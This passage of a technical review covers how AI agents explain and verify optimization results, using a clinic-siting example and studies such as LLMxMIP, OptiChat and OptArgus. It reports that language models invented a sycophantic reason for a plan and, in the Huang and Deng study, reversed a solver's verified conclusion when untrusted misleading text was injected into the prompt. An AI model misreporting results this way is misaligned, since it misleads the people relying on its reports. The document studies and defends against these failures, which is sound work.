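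Finding the rule can be harder than solving the original problem. Goerigk, Hartisch and Merten (2026), in *Sparse Linear Surrogates for Interpretable Budget Allocation*, replace trees with short formulas, such as "the share of the budget for maintenance is 0.2 plus 0.6 times the share of production that breakdowns disrupt". Their exact method hit its one-hour limit in most cases. So if somebody asks why the formula uses 0.6 rather than 0.5, the answer may again be that this was the best formula found in time. The people applying the formula can still see exactly how it treats each case.

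### Rewarding similarity to past decisions

Aigner, Goerigk and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Data-Driven Explainability in Mathematical Optimization*, keep the solver but change what it optimizes. A plan counts as explainable if it resembles what people did in similar situations before. The solver minimizes

$$\alpha \cdot \text{cost} + (1-\alpha)\sum_i \lambda_i \cdot (\text{distance from past solution } i),$$

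where $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two goals. The weight $\lambda_i$ is larger for more similar situations and negative for past solutions that people regard as mistakes.

Suppose the authority once faced similar figures and opened West and South, and the agent now subtracts 0.75 thousand visits for every site where a plan differs from that decision. The North and East plan differs at all four sites, so its score drops from 17 to 14. The West and East plan differs at two and scores 14.5, now the best score. "We did something similar last time" is a true reason for choosing it, because North and East would have scored highest without the penalty. But it is a weak justification unless the earlier decision was a good one.

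On an artificial network of two street grids joined by three bridges, routes had to become about 20% longer to raise their average similarity to past solutions from 0.7 to above 0.9, where 1 is the most similar route possible. On Chicago's roads, full similarity required an increase of less than 3%. The past solutions in these tests were the shortest routes for their own traffic conditions, so an organization whose past routes were less efficient would probably need a larger increase to match them.

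Aigner and colleagues warn that a badly chosen measure of similarity can seem to explain anything. For example, every route satisfies a measure that checks only whether the route uses some road out of the starting point. They also warn that repeating past decisions can be unfair, for instance if the same workers always get the unpopular shifts. In the clinic case, a site that lost last time would start this time at a disadvantage.

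When two plans are equally good, an agent can choose the more readable one without making the result worse. In *Unpacking Interpretability*, Pegler, Jäkel and colleagues (2026) asked 73 people to compare pairs of equally good ways to pack items into bins and pick the one that was easier to understand. People tended to pick the one closer to what a simple greedy rule would produce. An agent could use such a preference to break ties, as long as it says so.

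### A readable copy explains only itself

The authority could let the solver decide and then fit a readable rule to its decisions for the public, but the rule may not match every decision. For budgets from 9 to 13, for example, it could publish this rule: "If the budget is at least 12, open North, East and South. Otherwise, open North and East." This rule matches the solver's best plan at budgets of 9, 10, 12 and 13, but not at 11.

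At 11, the solver opens North and West. If the authority decides by the published rule, West gets no clinic and the plan brings 2,000 fewer visits than it could, but the rule fully and accurately explains the decision. If the solver decides, West gets a clinic, contrary to what its residents would have concluded from the rule.

The rule also doesn't give the reason for the solver's choice at a budget of 10, although the two agree there. If North's forecast fell to 8 thousand visits, the solver would switch to West and East, while the rule, which depends only on the budget, would still open North and East. A high rate of agreement on past cases shows that the copy has predicted well so far, but the copy may not use the same reasons as the solver, and the two can disagree as soon as something the copy leaves out changes. If an authority wants residents to rely on the rule, it has to choose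 its clinics with the rule rather than the solver.

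## Putting the explanation into words and testing it on people

The calculations so far produce numbers, sets of constraints or alternative plans, but West's residents will read sentences. A language model usually writes these sentences in an AI agent, a step researchers call *narration*. It can write a false sentence about a correct result as fluently as a true one, so an explanation can be wrong even if every calculation behind it was right.

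### Asking the language model directly

The quickest way to get an explanation is to give a language model the plan and the data and ask it why the optimizer chose that plan. Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces* with a degree planner, an optimizer that spreads a student's university subjects over six semesters to build the skills for a chosen job. The planner had put Programming Fundamentals in semester 2. When the researchers asked why it was not in semester 3, the language model answered that this would violate "prerequisite timing" for other subjects. The correct answer was that the two plans tied, because a plan with the subject in semester 3 breaks no rule and scores just as well.

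The question assumes that there is a reason. Lera-Leri and colleagues think the language model accepted this assumption without checking it, and they connect the mistake to *sycophancy*, the tendency of language models to agree with their users. They give only one example, so we don't know how often this happens.

The invented reason was a sensible guess, because prerequisites often determine where a subject goes. For the clinics, the obvious guess is that West, the most expensive site, cost too much. A language model could give that answer to any question about West, even in the version where West's forecast is 10 thousand visits and a plan with a clinic there ties for first place. The agent that explained the idle factories in Xie's supply network made the same kind of guess.

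An agent that can run code could solve the problem again before answering, but a plain request for an explanation doesn't make it do so.

### Computing the reasons first

A safer approach is to calculate the reasons and use the language model only to write them up. Lera-Leri and colleagues built LLMxMIP on their earlier system, which finds an irreducible set of constraints that rules out the questioner's alternative and then links the constraints that share variables. LLMxMIP gives GPT-4o the problem description, the plan, the question, the reasons in plain English and the links between them, and GPT-4o writes a short explanation. The calculation also tests the premise of the question before GPT-4o writes anything. If the alternative is as good as the plan, there is no conflict to find, and the system reports a tie.

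The researchers compared two prompts on 130 questions about degree plans at Western Sydney University and about project schedules. One prompt contained the reasons and the links, and the other contained the same reasons as a plain list.

| Average per explanation | Degree plans, with links | Degree plans, list only | Projects, with links | Projects, list only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the reasons mentioned | 84% | 64% | 85% | 69% |
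| Length in words | 82 | 62 | 107 | 85 |
| Years of education needed to read it | 20.8 | 20.9 | 15.6 | 16.5 |

The links made little difference when there were fewer than five reasons. With five to ten, they raised the share of reasons that GPT-4o mentioned by about 30 percentage points. Both prompts contained the computed conflict, though, so the experiment measures the value of the links, not how much better the method is than asking a language model directly.

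The last row of the table is an estimate, based on word and sentence length, of the years of education a reader needs. Taken literally, the degree explanations require about 21 years, but they are intended for people who are still choosing subjects for a bachelor's degree.

Explanations that mention a high share of the reasons can also contain false statements. The paper's abstract mentions fewer errors, but the study reports no error rate. Its main sample explanation, about why Programming Fundamentals is not in semester 4, mentions all eight reasons, and the researchers describe it as free of mistakes. But it says that Programming Techniques and Object Oriented Programming both "need to be completed" before a compulsory operating systems course. The rule requires only one of the two, and the recommended plan leaves out Object Oriented Programming. A student who believed the explanation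 would conclude that the plan breaks the rules.

Speed is less of a problem. For the degree plans, finding the conflict took about a hundredth of a second, roughly as long as making the plan. For the project schedules, it typically took a few seconds, as with the earlier system. These times exclude writing the explanation, which the researchers consider negligible next to the longest solver runs, but which is probably the slowest step for the degree plans.

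### Editing the problem and solving again

Many people who question a plan want to know what would happen if something changed. *Large Language Models for Supply Chain Decisions* (2025) gives examples such as "Can we still fulfill all demand if we shut down factory F?" and notes that the code for such a question is a small change to the original optimization model. A language model can write the change and leave the calculation to the solver.

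Li, Mellou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models for Supply Chain Optimization*, describe an early system of this kind, OptiGuide, which Microsoft built for its own planners. It works like this:

1. A user asks, for instance, what would happen if supplier 1 could not ship to roastery 2.
2. A language model writes the code for the change, here a constraint that sets the shipment to zero.
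3. A safeguard checks the code and sends it back if it fails.
4. The solver runs on the changed problem.
5. The language model reads the results and writes an answer.

Microsoft used OptiGuide for the system that assigns servers to its data centers. Before that, answering one such question took more than three operators and an engineer.

In tests on five supply chain problems, GPT-4 reached 93% accuracy when its prompt included worked examples of the same kind of question. It reached 84% at best with ten examples of other kinds, and 59% with no examples. A group of similar questions, usually 10 to 30, counted as a success only if the system answered all of them correctly.

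Li and colleagues also saw code that ran without errors but was completely wrong, for example because it matched the wrong name. Some questions were also ambiguous, such as "Can we dock this fifteen days earlier?", which could mean earlier than today, the planned date or the deadline.

Two edits that both look correct can behave differently. To rule out a shipment, the language model might forbid it or give it a cost of ten billion. Li and colleagues accept both versions because they lead to the same plan, but the plans match only if the demand can be met another way. Otherwise, the ban makes the problem infeasible, while the huge cost produces a plan with an absurd total, which the language model might then report as a forecast.

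#### Ready-made functions or new code

Chen, Constante-Flores and colleagues (2025), in *OptiChat*, reduce the amount of code the language model has to write. Their system has ready-made functions for four types of question, and the language model only chooses a function and fills in its inputs. It writes new code for "why not" questions, because users can propose any alternative they like. The researchers tested it with 172 questions about 24 optimization models. The table shows the results for o3, the best of the four language models they tried:

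| Type of question | Example | Correct with functions | Correct with new code only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing | How much more capacity would make a solution possible? | 89.7% | 33.3% |
| Retrieval | Which aircraft fly this route? | 97.4% | 84.6% |
| Sensitivity | How does profit respond to customer orders? | 94.4% | 0% |
| What if | Can we meet demand with a 10% lower emissions limit? | 87.2% | 92.3% |
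| Why not | Why not build a boiler or a furnace? | No function | 78.4% |

The language model could edit a number and solve again without help, but it was poor at writing its own code to find a conflict or a shadow price. The functions also include a safeguard for problems with whole-number decisions, where shadow prices fail. If somebody asks for a sensitivity analysis of such a problem, OptiChat declines and suggests naming a specific change to solve for.

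Some wrong answers came from code or function calls that failed, and some from choosing the wrong type of analysis. Others were logic errors, where everything ran but answered a different question from the one the user asked. Logic errors made up 22% of the errors with GPT-4.1 and 65% with o3. Combined with the overall error rates, that is roughly 3% of all questions for GPT-4.1 and 7% for o3. The counts are small, but the stronger language model may have made more of the errors that a user is least likely to notice. (Language models have improved a great deal since these tests, so the accuracy figures are probably too low for a system built today.)

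Neither study shows how often the final text is right. Chen and colleagues scored the choice of function or the new best value, and reported that the language model did not misread any correct function output. Yet one of their sample answers includes the claim that "any unit decrease" in customer orders loses $86.3. That number is a shadow price, which holds only over a limited range, so the calculation does not support "any".

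### Why a verified result doesn't verify the sentence

A solver's certificate proves a statement about the optimization model, but it doesn't prove that an English sentence reporting the result is accurate. To study this gap, Huang and Deng (2026), in *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops*, gave five small open language models a logic solver's verified yes-or-no answers and asked them to report the conclusion.

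Under normal conditions, the language models were almost always right. When the prompt also contained misleading text from an untrusted source, they reversed the conclusion in 61% of cases, or in 14% when their instructions warned them about such text. In more than half of the reversals, the language model repeated the solver's answer correctly, then drew the opposite conclusion from it. A check that only compares the repeated answer with the solver's output would miss these cases.

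Huang and Deng prove that a check can catch every reversal without false alarms only if it compares the stated conclusion with the one that follows from the solver's answer. But software that can make this comparison already has the correct conclusion, so it might as well print that conclusion directly instead of having the language model write it.

This advice also applies to optimization, although the tests covered only logic problems. An agent that chooses clinics may read letters from residents or notes in a data file, and some of that text may be wrong or partisan. Ordinary code can print "optimal", "infeasible" or "16 thousand visits" without showing any of that text to a language model. Giving the reasons for a plan is harder, because the word "optimal" does not determine which reasons to give, so the sentences that explain a plan need separate checks.

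### A routine for checking the text

An agent can combine these ideas in five steps:

1. **Settle the answer first.** Add the questioner's alternative to the saved optimization model and solve again. The alternative turns out to be infeasible, worse, tied or better, or the run stops without settling it. Ordinary code writes the sentence that reports which.
2. **Fill in the facts.** The language model writes around placeholders, and code inserts every number, site name and solver status from the output.
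3. **Extract the claims.** Split the finished text into separate claims, and give each one a test that it could fail.
4. **Recompute.** Run the tests. Correct or delete every claim that fails, and delete any claim that has no test.
5. **Look for omissions.** If the text explains a conflict, check that it mentions every constraint involved.

Suppose the language model drafts this reply to West's residents: "A clinic in West would have put the plan over budget. We considered West and East, but North and East will bring 17 thousand visits, the most that the budget allows. West also needs a clinic less. With a larger budget, West would get one."

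| Claim | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| North and East bring 17 thousand visits | Add up the forecasts | True |
| No affordable plan brings more | Check the solver's bound or certificate | True |
| A clinic in West would break the budget | Require a clinic in West and solve again | False: West and East cost exactly 10 |
| The agent considered West and East | Search the log | False: the solver never evaluated this plan |
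| West needs a clinic less | Look for need in the objective and constraints | Unsupported: need is in neither |
| With a larger budget, West would get a clinic | Solve again for several budgets | True at 11, false at 12 and 13 |

Only the second half of the second sentence can be kept. The corrected reply could read: "Clinics in North and East will bring 17 thousand visits, the most that the budget allows. The best plan with a clinic in West is West and East, with 16 thousand. West would get a clinic with a budget of 11, but not with 12 or 13."

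The same routine would have caught the mistake in the degree explanation, which was the claim that the student must complete both programming courses before the one on operating systems. The recommended plan satisfies every rule with only one of the programming courses, so the claim is false. Testing it doesn't require a new solver run.

The third step is the weakest because a language model will normally extract the claims and may miss some, especially implied ones. For example, "Despite its high cost, North won" contains no false number, but it suggests that North is an expensive choice, even though North offers the most visits per unit of cost. Short replies help, as does asking a second language model to extract the claims independently.

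The routine also does not catch a misread question. If the agent took "Why not West?" to mean "Why not West as well as North and East?", every recalculation would use the same wrong constraint and confirm the misleading answer. The reply should therefore include the constraint in words, such as "This answer requires a clinic in West and lets the other three sites change." Residents can then object if they meant something else.

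### Satisfied readers

A true explanation may still be useless to its readers. In *Contrastive Explanations of Centralized Multi-agent Optimization Solutions*, Zehtabi, Pozanco and colleagues (2024) ran two experiments with nearly 250 people in total. Their system, CMAoE, adds the outcome a person wanted to the problem and solves it again, penalizing every decision that differs from the original plan to keep the comparison short. A brief explanation gives only the loss in the total, and a full one also lists who gains and who loses. For West, the brief version would be "1 thousand fewer visits", and the full version would add that West gains 9 thousand visits and North loses 10 thousand.

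In the first experiment, 207 computer science students saw plans for shared storage, task assignments, wedding seating or delivery routes. The researchers deliberately made each plan bad for the participant. Participants rated their satisfaction with the plan and their desire to complain from 1 to 5, read an explanation, and rated both again. A control group read only "Sorry, this is what the algorithm generated".

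| Average rating afterwards | Satisfaction: apology | Satisfaction: full explanation | Desire to complain: apology | Desire to complain: full explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | 1.58 | 2.77 | 4.11 | 2.97 |
| Tasks | 1.63 | 2.59 | 4.00 | 2.89 |
| Seating | 1.40 | 2.54 | 4.15 | 3.42 |
| Routes | 2.04 | 2.92 | 3.64 | 2.85 |

The content of the explanation clearly mattered, since the apology did little. Participants still disliked the plans on average, which is reasonable because the explanations did not improve the plans. They rated the full explanations well above the brief ones for seating and routes, but the ratings were much closer for storage and tasks.

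Only the second experiment, with 40 participants and two domains, compared contrastive with counterfactual explanations. For storage, the desire to complain fell from 4.42 to 3.05 after a contrastive explanation and to 3.81 after a counterfactual one, a statistically significant difference. For seating, the scores were 2.59 and 2.60, respectively.

Zehtabi and colleagues also conclude that contrastive explanations improve satisfaction more than counterfactual ones. The storage ratings support this, with an average of 2.68 for contrastive explanations and 2.19 for counterfactual ones. In the seating test, the two were about the same, at 3.09 and 3.00, and neither seems to have helped, since average satisfaction was 3.23 before any explanation. The experiment left out delivery routes because counterfactual advice to change the distance between two places is useless.

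The value of fewer complaints depends on the plan. Every plan here was optimal for the problem as written, but in practice, complaints are one way an authority finds out about a bad forecast or a missing constraint. An explanation that calms people equally well when the plan is wrong would make those errors harder to find, and satisfaction ratings cannot show whether this is happening.

### Better decisions

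*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) proposes valuing an explanation by how much it improves people's decisions. This requires a task with a right answer and a payoff for each possible decision.

Suppose reviewers see 100 plans from AI agents, 20 of which come from wrongly written optimization models. They approve each plan or send it back, and score a point for every correct decision. Approving everything scores 80. An ideal reviewer who uses all the evidence in the files scores 100, provided there is enough of it. Real reviewers without explanations approve all the sound plans but catch only 5 of the faulty ones, which scores 85. With explanations, they catch 12 but also send back 3 sound plans, which scores 89.

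| Quantity | What it compares | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretic value | Ideal use of all the information with no information about the individual case | 100 − 80 = 20 |
| Human-complementary value | Ideal use of all the information with the best use of people's unaided decisions | 100 − 85 = 15 |
| Behavioral value | People with the explanation and people without it | 89 − 85 = 4 |

Researchers can calculate the theoretic and human-complementary values before anyone reads an explanation. If the theoretic value is close to zero, even a perfect explanation can't help much with this task. If the human-complementary value is close to zero, people already use the available information. To measure the behavioral value, researchers need an experiment in which they randomly assign who gets an explanation. In the example, the explanations deliver 4 of the 15 available points, so better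 ones could help much more.

Guo and colleagues also prove that an explanation adds nothing for an ideal reader who already has the information it was computed from. This applies to solver explanations, since a reader with unlimited time and skill could derive a conflict or a shadow price from the optimization model. Explanations are useful because real reviewers can't do that.

The researchers applied their measures to two earlier experiments in which an AI helped people classify texts. In one, people had to spot fake hotel reviews. Highlighting the words that mattered to the AI raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points, and showing similar reviews raised it by 8. Highlighting random words raised it by 7, and the margins of error overlap. Random highlighting contains no information about the review, so better accuracy does not prove that people used an explanation's content.

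In the other, people judged whether reviews of books and beer were positive. None of the four kinds of explanation raised accuracy by more than about 1 point, and one lowered it by 2 points for beer. By the researchers' measures, the explanations contained little information that people weren't already using. The researchers could have found this out before running the experiment.

Readers can also fail to use information they are given. In a third test, a language model stood in for the human reviewer. It had to decide whether a different, small language model had been trained on toxic comments, based on features found inside that model. Three features contained nearly all the useful information, but they raised the reviewer model's accuracy by only 2 points, and five features raised it by 4.

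#### Following the system when it is wrong

*Over-reliance* means accepting a system's recommendation even when it is wrong. Explanations could reduce it by exposing errors, or increase it by making the recommendation look well founded. In the example with 100 plans, reassuring explanations might lead reviewers to catch 2 faulty plans instead of 5. Their score would fall to 82, and the behavioral value would be −3, even if the reviewers liked the explanations.

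The evidence on AI systems in general is not encouraging. Guo and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which explanations did not significantly improve AI-assisted decisions. The persuasive explanations of wrong answers that Herrewijnen and colleagues mention are another reason to doubt that explanations help. The random highlighting may be one too, if it worked by making people more willing to follow the AI, since that helps only when the AI is right.

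These results are mostly about classifiers and may not transfer to optimized plans, whose explanations people can check line by line. The CMAoE experiments can't show whether the results transfer, because they included no faulty plans for people to accept by mistake.

A suitable trial would include some plans based on wrong inputs. For example, an experimenter could enter North's cost as 4 instead of 5. The solver would then open North and West, which actually cost 11 together. A faithful explanation would be that the two clinics cost 4 and 6 and bring the most visits within the budget. A reviewer who knows North's true cost could spot the error from that sentence. The experimenter would count how many reviewers spot it, with and without the explanation, and how many sound plans they reject.

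## Checking that the solver was given the problem as described

All the explanations so far start from the optimization model that the agent saved. If that model doesn't match the problem the authority described, an explanation can reflect the calculation accurately and still be wrong about the clinics.

Suppose the authority has only 10 to spend, but the agent writes the budget constraint as "cost at least 10" instead of "cost at most 10". The solver's plan opens all four clinics, which cost 18 and bring 31 thousand visits. The solver also proves that no plan is better, and a separate checker would accept the proof. "Closing West would lose 9 thousand visits" is a faithful explanation of this plan, and solving again confirms it, even though the plan costs 8 more than the authority can spend.

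### Formulation errors

Anyone can see that 18 is more than 10. Other errors are harder to notice, and each one makes some statements true of the written problem that are false of the real one:

| Error | What the agent wrote | Solver's plan (thousand visits) | Faithful, but false about the clinics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped constraint | Cost at least 10 | All four, 31 | "A budget of 19 would leave no possible plan." |
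| Missing constraint | No budget limit | All four, 31 | "Cutting the budget would not close any clinic." |
| Dropped objective term | West's visits left out | North + East, 17 | "No forecast, however high, would get West a clinic." |
| Swapped data | North's cost as 6, West's as 5 | North + East, 17 | "With a budget of 9, West would replace North." |
| Wrong unit | West's visits multiplied by 10 | West + East, 97 | "West brings more visits than the other three sites together." |

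With the dropped term and the swapped costs, the solver still returns the right plan and total, so comparing its answer with a known one would not reveal the errors, but the explanations are wrong. If the agent told West's residents that no forecast could help them, they would have no reason to dispute theirs, even though 1,000 more visits would produce a tie.

An agent can also write the optimization model correctly but misreport the result, for instance by copying the relaxation's 18⅔ thousand visits instead of the plan's 17 thousand.

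Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *OptArgus*, list 83 types of error: 18 in the objective, 18 in the decision variables, 31 in the constraints and 16 in the code. An example of a variable error is letting the solver open a third of a clinic. Specialists in operations research then labeled 6,292 attempts by 13 language models at 484 problems. They found variable errors in 1,126 attempts, code errors in 675, constraint errors in 571 and objective errors in only 92. Among the attempts with the right optimal value, the share that still contained an error ranged from 1.0% to 31.1%, depending on the language model. (The researchers left out stronger ones such as GPT-5.4, which would have made too few errors on problems this easy.)

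Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ORSMT*, describe a typical hidden error. A language model had to decide how many boats, planes, trains and trucks to make from limited wood and steel. Its written formulas required at least as many planes as boats, but its program required at least as many boats as planes. The best plan is to make 89 trains and nothing else, so both versions give the correct value, 623. But if a user asked about making one plane and no boats, the solver would report that this plan breaks a rule, although the written formulas allow it.

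### Three tests that need no correct answer

An agent at work has no correct answer to compare with, but some facts hold for every correct version of a problem, whatever its answer. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (Li and Hai, 2026) turns these facts into tests that change a number, solve again, and look for a result that no correct version could give.

The simplest check is that a larger budget must never lower the best total, because the authority can still afford every plan it could before. In the version with "cost at least 10", every budget up to 18 gives 31 thousand visits. At 19 the problem has no solution, because all four clinics together cost only 18. More money can't make every plan impossible, so the optimization model must be wrong. The change in budget has to be large enough, since a budget of 11 wouldn't have revealed the error. Similarly,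 a higher forecast can't lower the best total, and a higher building cost can't raise it.

Another test is to give one option a prohibitive price, which should have the same effect as removing it. If West's clinic cost a million, the best total should be 17 thousand visits, the same as with West closed at the original prices. The version with swapped costs fails this test because it applies the million to North, so the solver opens West and East for 16 thousand visits. This version passes the budget test, because a larger budget improves its result as it should.

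Finally, swapping all the data of two interchangeable options should change only the names in the best plan, not its value. North and West are interchangeable because each has one cost and one forecast, which the optimization model uses in the same way. If the program mistakenly multiplies West's forecast by 10, the total is 97 before the swap and 107 after it. If the program mistakenly drops West's visits, the swap lowers the total from 17 to 16.

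The full set also includes a test for missing constraints. It cuts a limit to zero in cases where this must leave no feasible plan, and the optimization model fails if the solver still finds one. (The clinic budget doesn't qualify, because an authority with no money can still open nothing.)

Li and Hai prove that a correct optimization model passes every test if the tester knows what each number in the description stands for. A failed test therefore proves that the model has an error and shows which number exposed it, but passing every test doesn't prove that the model is correct.

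An earlier tool, ReLoop, uses a threshold instead. It shrinks a limit to a thousandth of its value and flags a possible missing constraint if the best value moves by less than 5%. This is a reasonable guess, but a correct optimization model fails the test whenever the limit has room to spare. In Li and Hai's example, a bakery chain can run three depots, and the cheapest plan leaves the one in Aston closed. Shrinking Aston's capacity doesn't change the best value, so the test flags a correct model.

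### What the tests caught

Li and Hai planted one error at a time in 326 reference optimization models for short word problems, producing 6,947 faulty versions. The tests flagged none of the reference models, while the threshold test flagged 54.9% of them. The tests needed about 25 solver runs per model, which took 0.014 seconds in total.

The tests caught 56.1% of the core errors, which are the first five in this table. The two columns show how much depends on having the reference available to decide which tests apply:

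| Planted error | Caught with the reference | Caught without it |
|---|---|---|
| Maximizing instead of minimizing, or the reverse | 100% | 100% |
| Flipped constraint | 73.3% | 49.6% |
| Dropped objective term | 44.2% | 19.9% |
| Missing constraint | 42.9% | 0% |
| Limits of two constraints swapped | 41.4% | 16.5% |
| One number multiplied by 10 | 38.8% | 38.5% |
| Constraint data of two options swapped | 27.1% | 26.8% |
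| Whole objective doubled | 0% | 0% |
| Extra constraint that never binds | 0% | 0% |

In the study, the tests caught a higher share, 70.0%, of a different mix of errors that includes missing constraints, dropped terms and swapped data. That figure covers only the cases where the researchers could certify a test's conditions in advance. In the other cases, the tests caught 23.5% of these errors.

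An agent at work has no reference, so the second column is the relevant one. Detection of missing constraints drops to zero there because the tester must take its list of constraints from the agent's own optimization model, and a constraint that isn't on the list produces no test. Li and Hai's software rejects an optimization model that omits a number given in the description, so it would catch a missing clinic budget but not a missing rule that contains no number.

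The tests also catch some errors that comparing answers would miss because the optimal value stays the same. Among the planted errors that a test could in principle detect, 1,321 were of this kind, and the tests caught 40.4% of them.

False alarms do harm when software acts on them automatically. On one set of 644 problems, a language model wrote up to eight usable optimization models for each, and a majority vote among their answers was right 43.6% of the time. Excluding from the vote every optimization model that the threshold test flagged reduced this to 29.8%.

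### What the tests miss

An extra constraint goes unnoticed if it doesn't bind in any of the runs. Suppose the agent invents a rule that the authority may open at most three clinics. The rule has no effect at budgets below 18. At 18, the authority could afford all four clinics and provide 31 thousand visits, but the solver would return a plan with three clinics and 26 thousand visits. The present plan is right, but a "what if" answer about a much larger budget would be wrong.

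Tests that change one number also fail to reveal many unit errors. If the program multiplies West's forecast by 10, raising the forecast still helps West and lowering it still hurts, so the results follow the expected pattern, only on a stretched scale. Swapping West's data with another site's exposes the error, but many problems have no two options similar enough to swap.

If the program multiplies all four forecasts by 10, no test can detect it. The best plan stays the same, so Li and Hai call this harmless, but the explanation would be wrong because the agent would promise 170 thousand visits.

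In the bakery problem, the best plan runs the depots in Brook and Carle for $2,760 a week, including deliveries. If the rule that Brook may ship only when it is running is left out, the cost falls to $2,150, because the solver's plan ships from Brook without paying the $610 a week to run it. The tests don't detect the error, and the agent can't recognize it from the lower cost because it doesn't know the correct one.

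### Why most flags came from misread text

The guarantee against false alarms depends on knowing what each number means. In the main trial, this information came from the references. In practice, a language model has to read the description and label each number, for example as a limit, a requirement or a cost.

Suppose it labels North's building cost as a budget. The tester then expects that raising this number from 5 to 7 can't reduce the total number of visits. But North and East together no longer fit within the real budget, and the total falls from 17 to 16 thousand visits, so the test fails even though the optimization model is correct.

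Li and Hai had a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, label the numbers and write the optimization models for one set of word problems. The tests flagged 155 optimization models whose optimal values were correct. In 119 of these (76.8%), the only fault was in the labels. Another 31 had a fault other than the one the test reported, and in the last 5 the test had identified a real error. The theorem still holds, but a failed test proves only that the labels and the optimization model disagree, and either may be wrong.

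Their remedy is to skip a test if the optimization model uses the number in a way its label doesn't allow, for example if it multiplies a decision by a number labeled as a budget. This reduced the false alarms from 155 to 13, but the tests also caught fewer of the wrong answers, 15.9% instead of 27.6%. An authority that reviews every flag by hand may prefer the stricter version. Li and Hai estimate that it is worth using once letting a wrong optimization model through costs about 1.4 times as much as reviewing a flag.

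### Language models as reviewers

Another approach is to have language models compare the optimization model with the description. In *Opt-Verifier* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), one language model describes the finished optimization model in words, and another compares this with an outline of the original problem. A second pair of language models checks the solver's plan. One explains what the numbers mean in practice, and the other looks for anything absurd.

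Checking the plan can catch errors that the falsification tests miss. In a warehouse problem, the reviewer noticed that Warehouse 5 was closed but still supplied 90 units to a customer, and concluded that the rule preventing closed warehouses from supplying customers was missing. This is the same error as in the bakery. For a large problem, the system runs the check on a toy version with about 10 warehouses and 20 customers to avoid solving the full one.

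On errors that language models had actually made, Opt-Verifier found a smaller share of the constraint errors than of the variable or objective errors. Comparing outlines found 67% of the constraint errors, while examining the plan found 79% of them and 72% of the parameter errors. Revising the optimization models using the reviewers' comments still helped a good deal. On a set of industrial problems, GPT-4o-mini solved 45% with the whole system and 24% on its own.

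It is less clear how often Opt-Verifier rejects correct work. In one of Liu and colleagues' tests, 90% of the samples were faulty, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have been right 90% of the time. Rejections by Opt-Verifier's outline check were right 92% of the time on easy problems, 89% on medium ones and 83% on hard ones. These figures are not evidence that it can recognize a correct optimization model.

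Zhang and colleagues tested Opt-Verifier on pairs of written formulas and programs. Its outline check flagged 86.9% of the pairs in which the formulas and program disagreed, and 58.2% of the pairs in which they agreed. The second figure overstates the false alarms, because Opt-Verifier looks for departures from the problem description, and the formulas and program can match each other while both misstate the problem. About 42% of the agreeing pairs had wrong answers. Even if Opt-Verifier was right to flag all of those, it must also have flagged at least 28% of the agreeing pairs with correct answers.

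One wrong rejection came from an arithmetic error. Five companies each had to build one store, and the best assignment cost 34. The reviewer proposed an alternative and gave its total cost as 34 too, but the costs it listed add up to 37.

OptArgus divides the review among four specialists, one each for the objective, the variables, the constraints and the code. A coordinator chooses which specialists to consult, and a final step removes duplicate findings. OptArgus reported no errors in 85.3% of 484 correct optimization models, compared with 48.3% for a single reviewer that used the same language model and list of errors. When errors were planted, its first finding was in the correct one of the four groups 76.7% of the time and identified the exact error 40.3% of the time. Li and colleagues show that dividing the work prevents many false alarms, though about one in seven correct models still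 gets one.

The wording of the instructions also matters. Zhang and colleagues had a language model review 1,452 optimization models along with their computed plans. When they asked for one overall judgment, it flagged 20. When they asked it to go through every constraint, variable and objective term, it flagged 783. These included 71% of all the models with wrong answers, but also 43% of all the models with correct ones.

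#### Combining opinions with proofs

Li and Hai compared their tests with a stronger reviewer, DeepSeek-V4-flash, on 132 planted errors and 60 correct optimization models. By majority vote over five reviews, DeepSeek caught 93.2% of the errors and wrongly rejected 11.7% of the correct models. The tests caught 47.7% of the errors and rejected no correct models. In most of their false accusations, the reviewers said that an optimization model should have required whole numbers, although the reference did not require them either.

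Of the 108 errors outside the two kinds that no test can detect, DeepSeek and the tests together caught 106. Both caught 62, DeepSeek alone caught 43, and the tests alone caught 1, so the tests add almost nothing to the number of errors found. They are still useful because, if the labels are right, the agent can send an optimization model that fails them back for correction without asking anyone, whereas a reviewer's objection has to be checked first.

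### Comparing the formulas and the program with logic

ORSMT, Zhang and colleagues' own system, uses an *SMT solver*, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all hold together. It translates the written formulas and the program into such conditions and asks:

1. Is there a plan that the formulas allow and the program forbids?
2. Is there a plan that the program allows and the formulas forbid?
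3. Are there two plans that the formulas and the program rank differently?

If the formulas have "cost at most 10" and the program has "cost at least 10", the answer to the first question is yes, because a clinic in North alone costs 5. The answer to the second is also yes, because clinics in North and West cost 11. Neither plan has to be the best one, so this method also finds errors that don't change the solver's answer. If the answer to all three questions is no, the formulas and the program describe the same decision, even if they look quite different.

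A similar check on the agent's report requires that the reported plan be feasible, that its value match the reported value, and that no better plan exist. A report of 18⅔ thousand visits for North and East fails because the value does not match.

These checks matter more as language models improve. The formulas and program disagreed in 33.2% of outputs from the smallest language model that Zhang and colleagues tried, but in only 3.4% from the largest. The share of faulty reports fell much less, from 17.4% to 13.6%. Some of these faults may only be rounding differences, because the comparison used exact arithmetic.

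ORSMT depends on correct translations, correctly matched variables, and the SMT solver, but not on a language model's judgment of whether two versions agree. When it cannot translate something or runs out of time, it returns "undecided". It settled 94.6% of 3,034 problems within ten seconds each, but only 4 of the 14 with at least 1,000 constraints. In another test, complete checks settled 13.1% of the questions on optimization models with 100,000 to a million constraints, which is about the size of the supply network that Xie's system planned.

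A more serious limit is that the formulas and the program can agree and both be wrong. In one problem, a buyer had to choose tour packages as cheaply as possible while meeting two minimum quality requirements. Both the formulas and the program left out these requirements, so the best plan was to buy nothing. That was still the best plan after ORSMT made the formulas and the program match. With the requirements restored, the cheapest plan costs 16,300.

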